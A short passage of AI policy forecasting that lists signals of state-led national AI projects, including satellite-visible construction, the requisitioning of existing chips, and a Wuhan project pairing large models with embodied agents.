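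A forecaster should lower both the use rate and the chance of a national project if China's publicly led computing centres still lack work in 2027 and its companies are still training separate models. The same applies if Congress passes another defence budget without the AI infrastructure money.

New construction gives the most warning of a state-led AI project, because satellites can photograph a large site long before it is running. A government could instead pool or requisition existing chips within weeks, leaving nothing new to photograph, so the first evidence might be cloud customers losing access.

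A different technical approach could also surprise forecasters. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a state-backed project in Wuhan that combines large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, as an alternative to relying on scale alone. If that approach matched the leading models with a small fraction of the chips, forecasters would have to revise the link they assume between computing power and capability, and they could not have predicted the result from counts of chips or budgets.
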